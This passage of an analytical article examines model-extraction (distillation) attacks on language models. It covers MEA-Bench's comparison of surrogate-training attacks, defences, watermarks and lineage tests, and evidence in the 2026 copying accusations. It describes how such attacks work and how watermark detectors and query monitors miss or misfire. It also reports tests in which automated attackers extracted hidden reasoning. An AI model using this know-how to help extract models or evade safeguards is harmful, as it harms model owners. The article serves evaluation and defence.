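- SODA starts from the finished SeqKD surrogate and trains it to prefer the victim's replies to its own.
- GAD trains the surrogate against a second model that tries to tell its replies from the victim's.
- LoRD trains the surrogate on comparisons between its own candidate replies, with the victim's reply as an anchor.

The prompts came from a pool of 100,000, of which 80 percent were requests from real chatbot conversations and the rest were questions from public datasets. Model Leeching put prompts from this pool into its own templates. QEDKS generated 997 more questions from three seed questions.

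Accuracy is the average score on six public tests of science, academic knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and school mathematics. Liu and colleagues measured fidelity by comparing the surrogates' replies with the victim's on 3,000 separate prompts, using a version of BERTScore that gives unrelated sentences a score of about zero. They also measured repetition, the share of four-word sequences in a reply that repeat earlier ones.

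| Attack | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 12.2% |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 12.4% |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 5.5% |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 11.9% |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 18.8% |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 56.3% |

The three highest accuracy scores are effectively tied. Model Leeching had almost the best accuracy but by far the lowest fidelity. It extracts the answer from each reply and discards the rest, so its surrogate doesn't learn how the victim explains things. Five of the six tests don't penalise this, because the evaluator only checks which of the listed answers the surrogate gives the highest probability. In the sixth, GSM8K, the surrogate has to write out solutions to mathematics problems, and Model Leeching scored 77.5 percent, compared with 84.8 for SeqKD and 84.1 for QEDKS.

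QEDKS trains on complete replies, which helps explain why it had the highest fidelity. But SeqKD also uses complete replies, and its fidelity was only 0.012 lower.

LoRD's more elaborate training did not beat SeqKD's plain training on the same replies. More than half of LoRD's accuracy deficit came from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, on which it scored 46.4 percent and SeqKD scored 58.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that more complex training doesn't guarantee that a surrogate gains broader abilities. This is fair, but the experiment doesn't show that LoRD is worse in general. They ran it for a single training period, which may be too little for a method that depends on repeated comparisons. LoRD's original experiments also trained and tested the surrogate on the same task, while MEA-Bench used a broad mixture of prompts.

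The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also ten times as high for Model Leeching and QEDKS as for SeqKD, and those two attacks went through their data twice instead of once. Liu and colleagues switched off the part of QEDKS that picks the next question by perplexity, one of the method's main ideas. The ranking therefore applies to these versions of the attacks.

Liu and colleagues trained every surrogate with small LoRA adapters of rank 16 instead of updating all its weights, and they did not tune the adapter settings for each attack. Full fine-tuning might copy more of the target model, and better settings might change how the attacks rank.

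Each result also comes from a single seed, and MEA-Bench's own results suggest that this matters. The ordinary SeqKD surrogate had 61.1 percent accuracy and 0.337 fidelity in the main comparison, but 58.3 percent and 0.374 in a separate experiment on rewriting replies, apparently with the same models, attack and budget. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the 2.8-point difference in accuracy is larger than the gap between SeqKD and QEDKS in the table.

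### A hundred times more queries

Liu and colleagues also ran four of the attacks with 100 and 10,000 queries. Each cell gives accuracy and then fidelity.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% / 0.343 | 61.10% / 0.337 | 60.54% / 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% / 0.344 | 61.12% / 0.338 | 61.44% / 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% / 0.337 | 61.05% / 0.073 | 56.30% / −0.009 |
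| QEDKS | 59.88% / 0.350 | 59.10% / 0.349 | 57.69% / 0.350 |

SeqKD's accuracy barely changed when its budget grew from 100 to 10,000 queries. Only SODA was more accurate with the larger budget, and by just 0.6 points. The fidelity of both attacks fell by more than half. Their repetition rose from about 12 percent to 46 percent for SeqKD and 41 percent for SODA, so the larger attacks seem to have damaged the surrogates' writing.

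The accuracy may be flat because the surrogates learned nearly everything useful from their first 100 replies, or because they learned almost nothing and the scores mostly reflect what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already do. The untrained surrogate's accuracy would help to decide between these explanations, but MEA-Bench's tables omit it, along with the victim's accuracy.

Without the victim's score and the untrained surrogate's score, nobody can calculate how much of the gap between them any attack closed. If the victim scored 75 percent and the untrained surrogate scored 50, SeqKD closed 44 percent of the gap with 1,000 queries. If the untrained surrogate scored 61 instead, SeqKD closed less than 1 percent, and QEDKS made its surrogate worse. The results can rank the attacks under these settings, but they can't show that any of them transferred ability from the victim.

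The second explanation seems more likely. SeqKD used 32 examples for each update, so 100 replies allowed at most four small updates, too few to teach a model much. Yet with 100 queries, accuracy and fidelity were nearly the same across all four attacks. The simplest reading is that these surrogates were still close to the untrained model. That would put the missing starting score at around 61 percent.

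If so, the starting fidelity was probably around 0.34. That would be plausible for two Llama models, which may answer similarly without any extraction. QEDKS's lead in fidelity could then mean that it preserved an existing similarity while other attacks reduced it. Testing the untrained surrogate on the same questions and prompts would easily settle this.

The ranking also changed when Liu and colleagues used different models. In most of their defence tests, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the surrogate started as Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. With 1,000 queries and no defence, QEDKS reached 63.3 percent accuracy and SeqKD reached 57.6 percent, whereas SeqKD had been two points ahead on the Llama models. A base model may have more to gain from the stronger training that QEDKS received, but the experiments don't test this.

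### Defences and watermarks

Liu and colleagues used the Qwen models to test several kinds of defence. Three of the defences alter the victim's replies to make them less useful for training. One of these, ADS, lowered QEDKS's accuracy by 3.5 points and SeqKD's by 0.8, but raised SODA's by 0.6. The other two, DOGe and Trace Rewriting, changed accuracy by about one point or less. They ran each setting only once, so most of these differences could be noise.

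Other defences inspect incoming queries in batches of 50. Two detectors, MMD and SEAT, flagged all 20 batches of QEDKS's generated questions. Of the 20 SeqKD batches, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one, probably because most of SeqKD's prompts came from real users. Neither detector flagged ordinary traffic, but that test had only four batches, so a detector that wrongly flags half of all ordinary batches would still pass it one time in 16.

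An owner can also watermark the victim's replies and look for traces of the watermark in a suspected surrogate. Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks, and for each they compared surrogates trained on watermarked replies with matching surrogates trained on ordinary ones. The table gives the results for one of the three, Radioactivity. The p-value is the probability of a signal at least as strong as the one observed if the surrogate had never trained on watermarked text, so smaller values are stronger evidence of copying.

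| Attack | p-value after ordinary replies | p-value after watermarked replies |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The detector gave almost the same result for the QEDKS surrogate trained on ordinary replies as for the one trained on watermarked replies, so it was responding to something other than the watermark. An owner who tested only the surrogate trained on watermarked replies would have found what looked like overwhelming proof. For SODA, the evidence was stronger for the surrogate trained on ordinary replies than for the one trained on watermarked replies.

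The other two watermarks did no better. ADFP's detector gave no signal for SeqKD or SODA and a negligible one for QEDKS. Liu and colleagues found the clearest separation for GINSEW with QEDKS, where the watermark raised the score from $6 \times 10^{-22}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-20}$. But the SeqKD surrogate scored $1.4 \times 10^{-20}$ without a watermark, so the higher score is not evidence of copying.

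These results don't prove that watermarks disappear in training. A surrogate that learned little from 1,000 replies would also pick up little of their watermark, and small adapters may limit what it learns even further. The tables also don't give the detectors' scores for the watermarked replies, which would show whether the signal was there to begin with.

The same problem affects the test of whether attackers can remove a watermark by rewriting replies before training on them. On the Llama models, SeqKD's p-value for Radioactivity was 0.309 after training on watermarked replies, 0.528 after training on paraphrased ones, and 0.797 after training on replies translated into French and back. Even the first value was too high to count as detection, so there was no successful watermark to remove. Rewriting did clearly harm the attacker's model, with translation reducing its accuracy from 58.1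 to 48.6 percent and its fidelity from 0.377 to 0.088.

### The lineage test

DuFFin tests for copying without altering the victim's replies. It gives the victim and a suspect model the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often their answers match. Liu and colleagues used 508 questions to compare three extracted Qwen surrogates with four controls they describe as unrelated.

| Model | Role in the test | Agreement with the victim |
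|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Control | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Control | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | Extracted | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Control | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Control | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | Extracted | 25.4% |
| SeqKD surrogate | Extracted | 25.2% |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen extracted model scores higher than a randomly chosen control. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. DuFFin's AUC was 0.167, because the extracted model scored higher than the control in only 2 of the 12 possible pairs. Two of the controls scored higher than every extracted model, so an owner who relied on this test would have suspected those two first.

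The choice of controls makes the result look worse than it should. One control, Qwen2.5-7B, is the model all three surrogates started from, and the two Qwen instruction models are related to the victim. Only the Mistral model is plausibly unrelated. The QEDKS surrogate scored higher than the Mistral model, and the other two surrogates scored lower. With only three surrogates and four controls, reversing the order of one surrogate-control pair would change the AUC by 0.083.

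One benefit of including the starting model is that it allows a before-and-after comparison, which the accuracy results lack. QEDKS raised agreement with the victim from 27.8 to 46.7 percent, though part of that gain may come from getting better at multiple-choice questions in general. SeqKD and SODA left agreement about two points lower than before the attack, a difference that could be chance on 508 questions.

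## Judging claims that a commercial model was copied

Unlike researchers running a controlled comparison, outsiders to the public disputes of 2026 don't know which models were trained on the victim's replies. The accuser has the account records, the accused company has the training data, and everyone else usually has only published summaries and the finished models. Outsiders can still ask what the account operators could see, which training stage produced what they wanted, and whether anyone measured the result. The published summaries partly answer the first two questions but contain very little about the third.

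### The accusations

In February, Google said a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model to try to clone it, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The same month, OpenAI sent the US Congress a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models.

Anthropic gave a more detailed account on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

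Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases on reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. If these observations are accurate, they are good evidence of who sent the requests and what they wanted. But the post doesn't include the underlying records or any test of the models that the three companies later built.

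In June, Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it.

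The agencies infer this dependence from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because a campaign's size doesn't show how well the resulting models would have performed without it.

Some details in the advisory also need checking. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The original R1 can't have learned from GPT-5, because R1 was released in early 2025, according to the same advisory. The agencies may have meant later updates, but they don't say so in the list. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which is an open-weight model, so listing it is not evidence of unauthorised access to a private one.

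OpenAI's report of 30 September, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, concerns a narrower target, the text in which the company's reasoning models work through a problem. Customers don't see this text, which OpenAI calls protected reasoning. The report describes operators who manipulated their exchanges with the models to make it visible. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

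The activity began at a low volume on 1 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and says it had fully disrupted that activity by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot AI, but couldn't tell whether all the operators were in one group. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the Moonshot link.

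The public evidence is weakest for the claim that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was copied. The news outlet The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on its outputs to train their latest models. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that this report rests largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support it.

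### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique.

Moonshot had already denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial, as reported, does not rule out that it used some replies from American models alongside other training data. Anthropic's February post includes no response from any of the three companies it accuses.

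The ministry is right that distillation is a common technique, and Anthropic calls it legitimate and widely used, but the dispute is about permission. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the activity a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. A company could breach those terms and gain nothing, so a breach doesn't prove that it successfully copied a model.

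### What the counts measure

A request leads to a copied ability only if the service returns a useful reply, the requester trains a model on it, and the model improves more than it would have with other data. The published figures count requests, exchanges, tokens and accounts, all of which come before training.

Even these figures depend on the accuser's judgement. Toner describes the 16 million exchanges as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". Identifying them can't have been simple, because the operators used resellers that also serve other customers. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with unrelated ones.

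According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in a later report that Moonshot had used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to relay almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days. A company might relay its customers' requests to answer them, to collect training data, or both, and the number of requests isn't enough to tell which.

The table applies the three steps to the main cases.

| Accusation | What the operators saw or sought | Training stage behind it | Published figure |
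|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Gemini's replies | Not established | Over 100,000 requests |
| Anthropic, February | Claude's replies, including grades and written-out reasoning | Probably mostly post-training | Over 16 million exchanges |
| US agencies, September | Replies and reasoning from four families of models | Probably several stages | Billions of tokens |
| OpenAI, September | Hidden reasoning | Probably mostly post-training | 16,000 requests in two days |

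The entries for training stage are estimates. Anthropic says the three companies wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, using tools and programming. Outsiders can't tell what later training added to these skills, because they don't have earlier versions of Claude.

One campaign can have several targets, as DeepSeek's did. Some requests used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. Others asked for step-by-step reasoning. A third group asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. A model trained on these answers might respond to political questions less like Claude does by default, so low fidelity on those questions would not show that the campaign had failed.

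A larger count also does not necessarily mean a better copy. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 samples, and those models improved greatly. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could supply more data than that. But in MEA-Bench, plain training on 10,000 replies produced a surrogate no more accurate than plain training on 100. Anthropic's count does not cover what the replies contained or how the companies trained on them.

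OpenAI's figures are less conclusive, because a request for hidden reasoning can fail outright. The 16,000 requests could have revealed a great deal of hidden reasoning or none. Tom's Hardware reports that the July attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that OpenAI gave no success rate. OpenAI also didn't identify the targeted models or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

Enforcement figures have a related weakness. In 2026, OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose sharply over the summer. The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. That estimate presumably excludes any campaign that Anthropic failed to detect.

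### How often attackers recovered hidden reasoning

The success rate OpenAI published on 20 November is from an internal test, not the July campaign. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes automated attackers that tried to recover the reasoning a model had generated for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0 percent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

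In a separate test, the attackers tried to extract the reasoning behind the current request. Their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese news report, adds that the tests were black-box and that the results combine six attacker models. The attackers adapted to the system's responses, which is a harder test than replaying a fixed list of prompts.

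The drop from 54.0 to 0.2 percent doesn't show the effect of the new safeguards alone, because the model also changed. The two are hard to separate completely because part of the protection comes from training the model to refuse such requests. But OpenAI also added filters and restrictions outside the model, and testing GPT-6 Astra with only those would show how much they contribute.

The 54 percent success rate also can't be used to estimate how many of the 16,000 requests from July succeeded. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the July operators were presumably querying earlier models. The operators may also have been more or less skilled than the automated attackers.

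A low success rate can still matter at scale. If each attempt had an independent 0.2 percent chance of success, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 pieces of hidden reasoning. An evaluator would also need to know how much of the reasoning an attacker had to recover for an attempt to count as a success. As with recovered training examples, a looser definition of a match would give a higher rate.

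### What hidden reasoning adds to a copy

The November post also covers a study of what happens after an attacker gets the reasoning. OpenAI trained copies of the same pretrained student model to test how much cyber skill each would gain from harmless material. One student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, while another learned from what users normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. The training material came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

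After supervised fine-tuning, the student that had seen the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO reports that the exact-reasoning student now did better only with the largest amount of computing tested for its answers, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable describes the result a little more favourably, saying the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets". Neither account gives the scores, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

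If $b$ is the computing budget for each answer, the study measures

$$A(b) = s_{\text{exact}}(b) - s_{\text{visible}}(b)$$

where $s_{\text{exact}}$ and $s_{\text{visible}}$ are the two students' scores. After reinforcement learning, $A(b)$ was positive at the largest budget and negative at smaller ones. Exact reasoning may have taught the student to work at greater length, which would help only with enough computing, but that is a guess. A claim that hidden reasoning makes a better copy therefore needs to state the budget and whether the student had further training.

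The difference also doesn't show how much the students learned from the teacher. Suppose the untrained student scored 20 percent, the one trained on visible output 45 percent, and the one trained on exact reasoning 50 percent. Hiding the reasoning would have prevented 5 of the 30 points of improvement, and an attacker could still have gained the other 25 from visible output. If the visible-output student had scored only 22 percent, hiding the reasoning would have prevented 28 of the 30 points.

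OpenAI concludes that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. Its results after supervised fine-tuning support this conclusion, but its results after reinforcement learning support it only at the largest budget. An attacker with the resources to run reinforcement learning may therefore lose little by using the model's visible output instead of its reasoning.

### Resemblance between finished models

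When an accused company publishes its model's weights, outsiders can at least compare the finished models. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and elsewhere ran a test with 90 questions, in which they gave open-weight models the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning and looked at how each one continued. For some prompts, Kimi K3's text was strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude Opus.

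The two other models are useful controls because they should have resembled Claude too if any capable model would continue the text the same way. The result is therefore some evidence that Kimi K3's training data included text like Claude's reasoning. It doesn't show how that text got there, and the researchers write that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

The value of such evidence depends on how often it would appear without copying. For any piece of evidence $E$,

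$$\frac{P(\text{copied} \mid E)}{P(\text{not copied} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{not copied})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{copied})}{P(E \mid \text{not copied})}$$

Suppose a test flags 80 percent of copies and 20 percent of other models. A positive result then multiplies the odds of copying by four. If one suspect in ten is a copy, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, so a flagged model is still probably not a copy. Testing only two models known not to be copies can't show that the false-positive rate is below 20 percent, because a test with a 20 percent rate would have a 64 percent chance of flagging neither.

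False positives are likely because many models are trained on the outputs of several others. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes this practice, distillation, as standard in the industry. It reports that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Allen Institute's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed ones. If one of those Chinese models had been trained on Claude's replies, Nemotron could pick up some of Claude's habits without Nvidia ever querying Claude.

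The absence of a trait is weak evidence too. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve their financial reasoning. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher's censorship score was 45 points higher for China-sensitive questions than for matched controls. The students improved at finance but were no more censored than the American model they started from. This is a company's study of its own models, and financial answers probably contain little political material, but it shows that a surrogate can learn a skill from its teacher without picking up one of the teacher's most recognisable traits.

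### Evidence that could settle a case

If two models shared more errors than unrelated models are expected to, that would be stronger evidence of copying than similar style, but a model with mixed ancestry could still be wrongly identified as a copy. The evaluator should include models that learned from the same public data as controls, and check whether the accused company's earlier models made the same errors before the alleged campaign. The choice of controls matters because two controls in MEA-Bench's lineage test scored higher than every extracted model.

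An inherited watermark could link a surrogate to its victim more directly, if the owner had marked the replies before the campaign. But people post chatbot replies online, and another developer may collect them without querying the victim. A detector can also react to something other than the watermark, as one did in MEA-Bench. An owner who tests many models will eventually get a false alarm. With a 1 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent tests of models that never trained on the marked replies is about 39 percent. The owner should therefore run the detector on many such models and publish those results too.

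Training records could show that the accused company put the victim's replies into its training data, which no test of outputs can show. An auditor would look for replies that match the victim's logs and are dated before the training run. A few matches could come from public web pages or a data supplier, so the auditor would need to trace where each batch came from. Finding the replies in the company's files also wouldn't prove that it trained on them, since it may have discarded them or used them only to test its models.

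Courts can sometimes obtain this kind of evidence. Interconnects, citing Elon Musk's testimony in his case against OpenAI, reported that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Such an admission can establish that a company used another model's replies, but not how much its own model gained from them.

To measure how much a model gained from the victim's replies, an auditor with the accused company's data would need to train the same base model twice, once with those replies and once with answers to the same prompts from another source. The substitute answers must be filtered as carefully as the victim's replies, or the auditor will credit those replies with an improvement that came from cleaner data.

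The result of a matched run isn't obvious in advance. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on its own output scored the same as one taught by the more advanced Chinese model. If an accused company's model behaved the same way, the company's records could prove that it had used the victim's replies, even though the matched runs would show no gain in accuracy from them.
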